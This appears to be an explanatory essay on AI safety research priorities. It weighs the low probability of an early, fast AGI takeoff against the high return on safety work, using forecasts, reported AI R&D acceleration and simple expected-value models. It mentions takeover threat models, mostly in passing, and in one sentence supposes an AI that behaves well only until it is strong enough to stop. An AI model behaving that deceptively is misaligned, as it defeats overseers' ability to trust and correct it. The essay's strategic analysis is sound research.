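# Early and fast AI takeoff: does the high return on safety research outweigh the low probability?

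## What are early and fast takeoffs, and how likely are they?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. In AI safety, a takeoff is the transition from about that level to AI far more capable than any human. An early takeoff begins much sooner than forecasters expect, and a fast one takes months or less. Safety research is work meant to make powerful AI systems do what people intend, and to let people notice and contain them when they don't.

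People who fund or do AI safety research have to decide which future to prepare for. Suppose a funder can support ten research teams. If AGI comes within two years, almost nobody will have prepared, and those teams may do a large share of all the work finished in time. If it comes in twenty years, which the funder thinks is much more likely, thousands of other people will have worked on the problem, and the ten teams will have done only a small share of the work. The funder needs a way to decide how to divide the money between these two cases.

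### Arrival date and takeoff speed

A forecaster's timelines are a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level. Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to far beyond humans. A "fast" or "hard" takeoff takes months or less, while a "slow" one takes years or decades. An early takeoff can be fast or slow, and so can a late one, which makes four possible cases.

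*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of an early and fast takeoff, a month-by-month scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The feared mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which a company uses its AI systems to do AI research, the research produces better systems, and those systems do the next round faster. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that if this happened in 2028, the United States would probably have the same president as today, and the leading AI companies and main technologies would be the same.

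An early but slow takeoff might also start in 2028, with AI systems that match human researchers. Each further step would need new chip factories and long physical experiments, so systems far more capable than humans would not appear until the late 2030s. Researchers would have ten years to study human-level AI before then.

A late and fast takeoff could begin in 2035, with nothing transformative before then. In Ord's sketch of that year, an investment bubble has burst and taken some of today's leading companies with it, China may be ahead on chips, and AI may have caused double-digit unemployment. In this example, a company then finds a better training method and goes from human-level to vastly superhuman systems between spring and autumn. A late and slow takeoff could begin in 2045, the forecaster Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work, and last two decades, while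 legislatures and safety researchers more or less keep pace.

"Early" means much sooner than the forecaster's own median, so 2030 is early for Erdil but not for some other forecasters.

### Probability, marginal return and leverage

The marginal return on research is the gain from one more unit of work, given all the other work that will be done. Leverage is the good that a given effort can be expected to do if a given scenario occurs. The expected value of working on a scenario is this leverage multiplied by the scenario's probability.

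In an example with invented numbers, a funder gives the early scenario a 10% chance and the late one 90%. If the early scenario happens, one extra team preparing for it would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2 percentage points, because so few others are working on it. If the late scenario happens, the same team would add only 0.1 points by preparing for that one instead.

- Early: 10% × 2 points = 0.20 points
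- Late: 90% × 0.1 points = 0.09 points

The early scenario is one-ninth as likely as the late one, but the team has twenty times the leverage there, so the product of probability and leverage is more than twice as large for the early scenario. If the funder thought the early scenario was only 4% likely, the products would be 0.080 for the early scenario and 0.096 for the late one, and the late scenario would be the better focus. The break-even probability for the early scenario is just under 5%.

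These returns are for the first extra team. A second team working on the early scenario would presumably add less, and a tenth team less still, so this kind of argument usually supports dividing effort between scenarios rather than putting everything into one. The conclusion also depends heavily on the probability of the early scenario. In the example, lowering that probability from 10% to 4% reverses the funder's decision, and actual forecasters disagree by much more than that.

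### The forecasts before November 2026

Ord's essay reports his own distribution and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who has long been a leading proponent of short timelines and directs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt gave his distribution in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering), published in April 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Ord's example of someone with long timelines is Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI.

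| Forecaster | What has to exist | Chance that it comes soon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as Forethought reports | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028 | 2030 |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development (R&D): removing every human would slow it by only about 5% | about 26% by the end of 2028 | about 2031 |
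| Ord, for Forethought | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | about 20% within five years | 2038 |
| Erdil, as Forethought reports | Full automation of remote work | no comparable figure | 2045 |

Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. AI systems could run a laboratory's research programme well before they could do every other job that people do remotely, so Greenblatt's milestone ought to come before Erdil's. But the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will progress, since Kokotajlo's milestone looks about as demanding as Erdil's and his median is fifteen years earlier.

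Each of them is also quite unsure. Kokotajlo's most likely single year was 2028, but he gave his milestone only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His 80% interval (the range that leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of his distribution) ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divides this distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Ord's own 80% interval is broader, from three years to a hundred.

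Greenblatt's rounder figures are 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Until early this year, his estimate for the end of 2028 was around 15%. He raised it after seeing AI systems complete software projects that would take a person months or years, as long as the results were easy to check, so that the systems could write their own tests and keep working until the tests passed. He weighed this against the systems' poor judgement about which ideas are worth the effort, which he thinks is improving substantially more slowly.

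His median estimate is also that AI will beat top experts across the board about 1.75 years after AI systems as a group start contributing more to AI research than humans do. That is quick by the standards of most technologies, but it isn't a fast takeoff by the usual definition, and going from top-expert level to far beyond humans would take more time.

Heads of AI companies tend to give earlier dates and looser definitions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take the subject seriously, which is a reason to treat the dates with some caution.

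### What changed in November 2026

On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the results of eleven weeks of work inside the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the extra speed to AI's help with the research, which human researchers still directed.

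*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response five days later, gives revised forecasts from several forecasters for two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. All of the project's forecasters now think this will likely arrive in 2027. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the first milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Under his model then, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer was less than 4%.

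Their reasoning rests on several extrapolations. If "research taste", the skill of picking experiments worth running, keeps improving in a straight line at its recent rate, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that employees report in their own work gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's record of how much of its R&D runs at each level of automation gives late 2027. They also took their full simulation model and kept only the simulated futures that match the acceleration METR found. This gave a median of February 2027, or somewhat later when they also required a match with the slower pace of last May.

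Agreement among the four methods is weak confirmation, because they draw heavily on evidence from a single company, some of it self-reported. In August, the same group wrote that they were struck by how well three other methods agreed and felt somewhat more confident as a result (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Three months later, their forecasts had shifted by a year or more.

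Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, goes further in one respect, arguing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound, because progress would be much slower if the pace doubled once and stayed there than if it kept doubling.

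Another reason for caution is that outsiders can't check the central claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible reading.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam reaches a different conclusion using internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the short-timeline forecasts implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not released the same kind. He and METR could both be right, because benchmark scores can rise quickly at one company while performance on messy everyday work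 improves more slowly at two others. I think the main thing the two camps would need to settle is whether benchmark scores or everyday work better predicts the automation of research.

The November forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project predicts what happens if nobody deliberately slows development, and Greenblatt's April figures likewise mostly left out aggressive policy responses. A funder needs the probability with slowdowns included, which must be lower. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, even without a slowdown. He worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the consensus, even among people who fear extreme risks, is that those risks are a few years away, not a few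 months.

### Which scenario counts as early now

The meaning of "early" has changed a lot in a decade. A 2015 model of the trade-off between probability and return used arrival within twenty years, by 2035, as its early case. Helen Toner writes, in an essay that Ord cites, that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant something like ten to twenty years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next thirty. Many staunch believers in long timelines now expect AGI in ten to twenty years. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the average estimate of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period.

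So 2035 is no longer early for most of the people in the table. It falls after Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's medians and only three years before Ord's. It is still early for Erdil, whose median is ten years later.

In one scenario that would count as early and fast today, AI systems take over AI research by roughly the end of 2028 and far surpass the best human experts within months. Ord's forecast makes this improbable, since the lower end of his 80% interval leaves about a 10% chance of transformative AI by early 2029, at any takeoff speed. The scenario would also be early by Erdil's forecast, which has a median of 2045. Greenblatt's April figures gave about a one in four chance of AI taking over AI research by the end of 2028, and the full scenario is less likely because it also requires a fast takeoff.

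The AI Futures Project now expects the first half to happen unless there is a deliberate slowdown. For someone who shares that view, the scenario with the least preparation is also a likely one, so there is no low probability to weigh against a high return. The trade-off matters to people with medians closer to Ord's or Erdil's, who think an early and fast takeoff is unlikely but still have to decide how much effort to devote to it.

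## Why would safety work count for more if AGI came early and fast?

In the funder's example, an extra team had twenty times the leverage in the early scenario. The number was invented, but there is a real argument for expecting a large gap. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord made it in a short essay in August 2014, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. If the takeoff is slow, safety researchers will have a period in which they can see the threat much more clearly and fit their work to it. This could make their work several times more valuable.
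2. Concern will also spread through society during a slow takeoff, and people may do hundreds of times as much safety work as everyone had done before.
3. A fast takeoff leaves no time for either of these things, so the outcome depends mostly on work that people finished beforehand.
4. An extra unit of work makes more difference when there is less work in total.
5. Therefore, an extra unit of safety research today makes more difference if the takeoff is fast.

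They concluded that researchers should generally aim today's direct technical safety research at fast takeoffs, as a hedge. For wider strategy, they recommended trying to make a slow takeoff more likely.

"Several times" and "hundreds of times" are guesses that the essay doesn't support with data or a model, but the argument doesn't depend on their accuracy. If "several" means three and "hundreds" means two hundred, a slow takeoff gets 600 times as much useful work as a fast one. If both guesses are five times too high, the ratio is still 24.

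The essay is about takeoff speed and barely covers the arrival date. An early arrival strengthens the argument because it also reduces how much work people can finish before the takeoff starts.

### Where the missing work would have come from

If AGI arrives early, there is less time for safety research beforehand. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety today and the field grows by 20% a year, which is close to the recent rate for technical staff. If AGI arrives in two years, they will have done 2,200 person-years of work. If it arrives in twenty years, they will have done about 187,000, or 85 times as much. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the last one, so doubling the staff won't halve the time it takes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that starting early helps with sequential research, but they expect the quantity of later work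 to outweigh this advantage.

A fast takeoff gives outsiders little chance to join safety work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that if people could watch AI approach and then pass human level over a decade, the problem might attract as much support as climate change, or more, because the danger would look imminent. Legislatures, universities and companies usually need years to agree budgets, hire people and train them on that scale, so a six-month takeoff would be over before most of the new staff had started.

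The people already in the field would also have no warning period. In a slow takeoff they could try their methods on AI about as capable as themselves, see which ones fail, and drop the work that turns out to be irrelevant. In a fast takeoff they would have to rely on methods they had tested only on weaker systems. This affects the quality of the work, so it would matter even if the same 1,000 people did all of it in both cases.

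A slow takeoff can also make earlier work obsolete. As *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out, AI that is very capable but not yet superhuman would bring large economic and technological changes that might make work on institutions or public policy irrelevant by the time it was needed. Policy work done today is more likely to still be relevant at the end of a three-month takeoff in 2028 than at the end of one that lasts fifteen years.

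Finally, only people who work on safety now or start very soon can affect what happens if AGI comes early. Somebody who joins the field in 2032 can do a lot about AGI that arrives in 2040, but nothing about AGI that arrived in 2028. In the forum discussion *How to factor urgency when comparing problems*, one commenter suggests treating urgency as a version of neglectedness that counts what other people will spend on the problem in future. By that measure, a problem that nobody works on today may not be neglected if thousands of people will take it up in time.

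The example can also include takeoff speed. Suppose 100,000 people work on safety throughout a ten-year slow takeoff, adding a million person-years, while a fast takeoff adds almost none. The last column of the table shows how much of the total comes from ten extra people who start today and work for two years.

| Case | Person-years before AGI | Person-years during takeoff | Ten people's share of the total |
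|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 2,200 | almost none | 0.9% |
| Early and slow | 2,200 | 1,000,000 | 0.002% |
| Late and fast | 187,000 | almost none | 0.01% |
| Late and slow | 187,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.002% |

With these numbers, an early arrival greatly increases the ten people's share of the total work if the takeoff is fast, but barely changes it if the takeoff is slow, because the million person-years of later work far exceed everything done before. So the argument for preparing for early AGI is much weaker for someone who expects AGI in 2028 followed by a ten-year takeoff. These shares measure only the quantity of work, and the value of the ten people's work would also depend on how much of it was still useful when AGI arrived.

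### "Soon, sudden and sharp"

Ord gave a more general version of the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), his book about risks that could permanently destroy humanity's potential. In chapter 6, he recommends prioritizing risks that are soon, sudden and sharp.

He gives three reasons for prioritising risks that could strike soon. People can put off work on later risks, but they have no second chance to deal with the early ones. Later risks will probably get more resources, as humanity becomes more powerful and more people recognise the danger. It is also easier to see what to do about a risk that is close, so work on it is less likely to be misdirected.

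A sudden risk does its damage quickly. A rapidly spreading pandemic, for example, may catch the public and policymakers off guard, while climate change gives them time to react. A sharp risk is one less likely to come with warning shots, which are smaller disasters that alert people before the big one.

An early and fast takeoff is soon and sudden by definition, but it need not be sharp. For example, AI well short of AGI might cause a serious accident in 2027, before a takeoff lasting only a few weeks in 2028. People would have a warning, though perhaps not enough time to do much about it.

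Ord's point about seeing more clearly what to do doesn't depend on how many other people are working on the problem. AGI that arrived in 2028 would probably use much the same technology as today's systems, which researchers can already experiment on. In 2014, they had no similar systems to experiment on. If AGI comes early, today's systems therefore make up for some of the warning period that a fast takeoff would remove.

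It is harder to say how much priority a risk that is soon, sudden and sharp should get. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* notes that the chapter doesn't explain how much weight each of the three properties should have. The chapter also doesn't say what to do when one risk is sooner but another scores higher on importance, tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness.

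Soon and sudden risks deserve priority largely because people will do less work on them before they strike. If a funder has already estimated how much work others will do in time, that estimate includes most of the effect of soonness and suddenness. Giving these risks extra weight would then count the same effect twice and exaggerate the case for working on them. Ord's rule is most useful to someone who hasn't made such an estimate and wants to know where to look first.

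### Two arguments that are easy to confuse with this one

None of the argument's premises is about how likely an early or fast takeoff is, so it doesn't imply that AGI will probably arrive early, although people sometimes take it that way. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave no probability for a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo and Erdil, whose medians are fifteen years apart, could still agree that an extra team would make more difference to a fast takeoff in 2028 than to a slow one in 2045.

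Probability still matters to the funder's decision, as in the earlier example. The 2014 essay doesn't give a probability below which researchers should stop focusing on a fast takeoff.

The argument is about how much one more researcher could do, not about how dangerous an early or fast arrival would be. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do think a slow takeoff is more likely to go well, and two of their three reasons also appear in the argument above: safety work would be better informed, and there would be much more of it. Their third reason, which has no direct bearing on how much one more researcher could do, is that a slow takeoff is more likely to leave many groups with powerful AI, since competitors would have time to catch up. They aren't sure this would be better overall. It would probably keep the balance of power closer to today's in the short term, and it would make the world less vulnerable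 to a single AI that behaved well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

The argument would still work if both kinds of takeoff were equally dangerous. Suppose each has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, perhaps because a slow takeoff gives governments more time to go to war over AI. A team working today finds a flaw in a method for monitoring AI systems. If the takeoff is fast, nobody else would have found the flaw in time, but if it is slow, one of the 100,000 later researchers almost certainly would have. So the discovery is worth more in a fast takeoff, and it could be even if a fast takeoff were somewhat safer than a slow one.

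Safety research can only help if there is some danger to reduce. If a fast takeoff had a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe, research could lower the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a very high risk doesn't guarantee that research is valuable, because the catastrophe might happen whatever anyone did.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* lists greater neglect and a greater risk of AI takeover as separate reasons people give for concentrating on short timelines. Together they make a stronger case than either does alone, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

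### How neglected is safety research now?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The corresponding estimate for 2022 was about 400 in total, although some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

The count mostly covers people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses academics and company researchers who do similar work under another name. It also includes some people at broader institutes who spend much of their time on other subjects. Readers of the analysis who work in the field thought the count was too low overall, and several named organisations it had left out.

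Even if the true number were three times as high, the field would be small. One reader compares it with green jobs in the United Kingdom, which totaled 690,900 full-time equivalents in 2023 according to official statistics, more than 600 times the estimate for AI safety worldwide. The comparison isn't fair, because the British figure covers whole industries and most of those people presumably don't do research. But it suggests that society could still multiply its work on AI safety by a hundred or more, as the 2014 argument requires.

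The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside what companies spend on making their systems more powerful. The imbalance may also be getting worse. A reader of the 2025 analysis estimates that the workforce making AI more capable is growing by 30% to 40% a year, compared with about 21% for technical safety staff.

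Funding for AI safety has grown much faster than staff. Figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of grantmakers, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, whose funding is expected to rise from $400 million to $1 billion. Funding from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is expected to rise from $60 million to $350 million, and from the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million.

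These totals are rough. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder passed it to another. The estimate for Longview assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, which many researchers wouldn't count as AI safety in the sense that matters here. Still, these problems can't explain the whole increase.

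Extra funding takes time to produce research. In January 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, announced that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Before such money produces results, an organisation has to recruit people, get them working well together and finish its projects. If AGI arrives in 2028, some of the research that donors are paying for now will come too late. The funding figures therefore make preparation for early AGI look less neglected than it is, and experienced researchers who could start next month may be scarcer than money.

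### What if governments and companies do the work anyway?

The argument depends on the prediction that a very large number of other people would take up safety work in a slow takeoff but not in a fast one.

The first prediction could be wrong. People might get used to increasingly capable AI and never treat it as an emergency, or they might worry about jobs and pay little attention to loss of control. Safety work would then be neglected in a slow takeoff too, and there would be less reason to focus on a fast one. The growth in funding is some evidence against this, since donors have responded strongly before AGI has arrived.

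But the same growth also narrows the gap between slow and fast takeoffs, because some of the extra people and money are arriving before any takeoff starts. If 10,000 people were already working on safety instead of 1,000, the field would do 22,000 person-years of work over two years at the same growth rate. The slow case would then have about 46 times as much work as the fast one, down from about 450 times. That is still a large difference, but it would be much harder to justify spending the funder's money on an unlikely fast takeoff.

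The 2025 count includes staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. The early and fast case depends most on how much more these organisations would do once a takeoff had begun. A company could move its own engineers from building AI to securing it in days, without waiting for a grant round. The AI systems that made the takeoff fast might also do safety research, if people could find a way to trust their results. Either response would bring far more safety work during a fast takeoff than the 2014 argument assumes.

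Whether companies would respond like this probably depends on competition. A company that is two months ahead of its nearest rival has a strong reason to keep its engineers on the next model, and a government may not learn what is happening until the lead is gone. If companies put capability first, most of the useful safety work has to be ready beforehand. If they would instead stop and move their staff to safety, funding another safety team now is less valuable, unless that team does something the companies couldn't quickly do themselves.

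The answer also differs between kinds of safety work. Companies already have commercial reasons to stop their products from embarrassing them or harming customers, so an outside team working on this may add little. Companies have weaker reasons to pay outsiders to look for dangers that would delay a release. An independent team needs expertise, equipment and an access agreement to test a company's models, and arranging all of that during a three-month takeoff would be very hard.

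## How does a low probability trade off against a high return?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) don't explain how to weigh a scenario's neglect against its low probability. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) built two small models of this trade-off using estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford.

The models compare two cases. In the "AI-soon" case, roughly human-level AGI arrives by 2035. In the "AI-later" case, it arrives in the fifty years after that. Cotton-Barratt leaves out later dates because work done in 2015 would probably matter less by then.

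Early and late AI call for different work. When a reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the forum post that announced the models, asked what work aimed at early AI would look like, Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AGI, working out how to contain such a system, and collecting good data on human values in case AI can learn values easily. He accepted that all of this could prove useless. For later AI, he thought it might be better to encourage more people to enter the field, which could take decades to produce results.

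Neither model has a term for takeoff speed, but speed can affect one of their inputs, the amount of work people do before they need a solution.

### Logarithmic returns

Nobody can estimate well how much work AI safety needs. It might be 100 person-years or 100,000. Cotton-Barratt's essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which the 2015 models draw on, describes such problems as having a hidden threshold. Work that reaches the threshold solves the problem completely, and anything less achieves nothing.

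Suppose researchers are sure only that the threshold lies between 100 and 100,000 person-years. That range covers three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000 and 10,000 to 100,000). They have no reason to prefer any of them, so they give each a one-in-three chance, and they spread the probability within each in the same way, so that every doubling is equally likely to contain the threshold. If x is the lowest plausible threshold and y the highest, the chance that a total of z person-years will be enough is:

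chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where "ln" is the natural logarithm. The chance is one in three with 1,000 person-years and two in three with 10,000. Each doubling of the total adds ten percentage points, whether it takes the total from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 20,000 to 40,000. These are logarithmic returns.

The gain from one more person-year is the slope of this curve:

marginal return = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

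One more person-year adds about 0.014 percentage points when the total is 1,000, and about 0.0014 when the total is 10,000. The term ln(y/x) is the same in both cases, so the marginal return is proportional to 1/z, and an extra person-year does a tenth as much good if other people do ten times as much work.

AI safety consists of many problems, some of which will be much easier than others. Cotton-Barratt gives a separate argument for logarithmic returns across a whole field. Suppose a field has about as many problems that take 100 person-years as problems that take 1,000, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. Solving all the easier ones gives roughly the same benefit as solving all the harder ones, for a tenth of the work. So if researchers start with the easy problems, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much work as the last.

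Some historical evidence supports logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while resources for science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, but so would other causes, such as stricter regulation of medicines, and nobody has run the same check on AI safety.

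The derivation also fails if part of the work is unavoidable. If any solution requires 1,000 person-years of routine testing, the first few hundred achieve nothing on their own, so the marginal return starts near zero instead of at its highest. This would matter most in an early scenario, where the total amount of work is small.

### The first model: what the work achieves directly

Cotton-Barratt's first model compares the value of a little extra work on each case. S stands for AI-soon and L for AI-later.

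v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

- **v** is the expected value of one extra unit of work aimed at that case.
- **p** is the probability of that case.
- **n** measures how relevant today's work will be when people need it. Cotton-Barratt calls the underlying problem nearsightedness, since it is harder to see what will help with a more distant problem.
- **r** is all the relevant work that everyone will have done by the time they need a solution, if that case is the real one.

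As in the funder's example, the model multiplies the probability of a case by the chance that the extra work makes the difference. Under logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to n/r. This puts r(L) in the numerator of the last fraction, so the more work people will do on AI-later, the better AI-soon work looks by comparison.

The full formula also has a term for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt leaves it out of the simple version because it can't change the answer much. Even if estimates of difficulty span six orders of magnitude for one problem and only three for the other, the answer changes by a factor of two.

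The researchers' median estimate of the probability ratio was 0.22, which means that AI-soon has about an 18% chance and AI-later 82%, given that one of them happens. Their median estimates were also that today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to AI-soon as to AI-later, and that AI-later will receive ten times as much work in total.

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra unit of AI-soon work is worth about three times as much as one of AI-later work, even though AI-soon is less than a quarter as likely. Without the tenfold difference in total work, an extra unit of AI-later work would instead be worth three times as much as one of AI-soon work.

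### The second model: when work leads to more work

The first model takes other people's work as fixed. In practice, a research team trains students, publishes results and attracts donors, so some of its work today leads to more work later. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, which is the opposite extreme, total work on each case grows exponentially, and raising the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher at every later date.

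Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the total is. It therefore makes no difference whether people need the solution in ten years or in fifty, and the only remaining question is how much it costs to raise the total by 1% now. If people have done 1,000 person-years of work on a case so far, ten more will do it. If they have done 3,000, it takes thirty. This gives:

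v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Here h is the work already done on each case. The median estimate was that AI-later had received three times as much as AI-soon.

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

By this model, AI-later work is about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in different directions, and he expects the truth to lie somewhere between them. The second model assumes that growth never levels off before AGI arrives. He considers this unrealistic, and it biases the answer towards AI-later. If the growth comes from governments and companies taking up the work once the danger is obvious, an extra team today would do little to increase it. The team's 1% share of the total would then shrink, and the first model would be closer to the truth.

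The second model is more plausible for work meant to grow the field. A training programme that brings fifty good researchers into a field of about 1,100 people could affect its size for years. Cotton-Barratt concludes that AI-later work is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and that people doing it should optimise for this.

A funder is most likely to face a choice between direct research for AI-soon and recruitment for AI-later, but neither model compares these two options. The first compares only direct effects, and the second compares only growth. Comparing direct research with recruitment would require an estimate of the ratio of the total work people will do if AGI comes soon to the work they have already done on AI-later. The 2015 researchers gave no such estimate.

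### How much do the estimates matter?

Eight researchers estimated the probability ratio after discussing it together, and five estimated each of the other inputs without discussion. The table shows the first model's result when one input is set to its lowest or highest estimate and the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Estimates | Result with the lowest | Result with the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
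| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 to 1.7, median 0.22 | 2.6 | 26 |
| Relevance, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Total work, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 0.46 | 9.9 |
| All three together | | 0.12 | 153 |

At one extreme, AI-later work is worth eight times as much as AI-soon work, and at the other, AI-soon work is worth 153 times as much. These extremes exaggerate the disagreement because they combine answers that may have come from different people. Still, Cotton-Barratt reports that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse a clear preference.

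Total work is the only input that can reverse the answer by itself. With the other two inputs at their medians, AI-later work is the better choice if AI-later will receive less than about three times as much work as AI-soon. One of the five researchers expected a ratio that low.

The first model's result doesn't depend much on the use of medians. The five figures for relevance and the five for total work can be paired in 25 ways, and with the probability ratio at 0.22, 19 of those pairs favour AI-soon.

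The second model is more evenly balanced. The five estimates of past work were 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. With the median probability, they give results from 0.22 to 2.2, and two of the five favour AI-soon. Using the extremes of both inputs, the results range from 0.17 to 17.

All these people worked at or with a single institute that studied existential risk, and they may have shared assumptions that outsiders would reject. Five answers are also too few to infer much about what a larger group would have thought. I put more weight on the form of the models than on the numbers. Cotton-Barratt also describes the form as his main contribution and would hesitate to take the output at face value.

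He concludes from the models that the values of AI-soon and AI-later work are probably within a couple of orders of magnitude of each other, so an unusually good opportunity in one case can easily be better than a typical opportunity in the other. The models are also weak evidence that people should do more AI-soon work.

Cotton-Barratt gives another reason to think the field was neglecting AI-soon, which doesn't depend on the models. If AGI has a 1% chance of coming soon, 99 times out of 100 the people who prepared for it will look foolish, even if their decision was sensible. Few people want to spend twenty years on something like that. He acknowledges that people also often prefer close, concrete problems, which would favour work on AI-soon, but he thought the fear of looking foolish was probably stronger. This may no longer be true, because many people in AI safety now expect AGI within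 a few years. Among them, it might be more embarrassing to have spent 2026 preparing for AGI in 2045.

### What if returns aren't logarithmic?

A more general assumption is that the marginal return is inversely proportional to total work raised to the power η (eta). Logarithmic returns are the case where η is 1. The higher η is, the faster the value of extra work falls as the total grows.

In the first model, this means raising r(L)/r(S) to the power η. The second model needs a similar change, because a 1% increase is no longer worth the same at every total. The results below use the 2015 medians. The author calculated the results for values of η other than 1.

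| η | Marginal return when total work doubles | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by about 30% | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 1 | halves | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 2 | falls by three-quarters | 33 | 6.6 |

If η is 0.5, the two kinds of work are equally valuable in the first model, and AI-later work is far more valuable in the second. If η is 2, AI-soon work is much more valuable in both. Nobody in the 2015 exercise estimated η, yet changing it from 0.5 to 2 changes the answer by a factor of about thirty, more than any other input does.

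There is some reason to think η is below 1 for AI safety, which is a new field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's work on how many of a field's contributors are first-rate. In mature fields that number rises with the logarithm of the total number of contributors, but in new fields it rises with the square root, which corresponds to an η of 0.5. However, Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

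He also tested invented fields in a spreadsheet. In one, researchers work on 100 equally valuable problems at the same time, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling the work from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduces the marginal return by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, so η is about 0.5 over that range. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9 and η is about 0.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this effect is common in real fields. It arises because the researchers run out of problems and concentrate on the few left, whereas in most fields more work leads to more questions.

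Funders have used different values of η for different causes. According to *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an essay on the mathematics of diminishing returns, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used an η of 0.375 in 2021 to model donations through GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The funder has since said it treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, which means an η of 1. With an η of 0.375, the first model would give 0.78, slightly in favour of AI-later.

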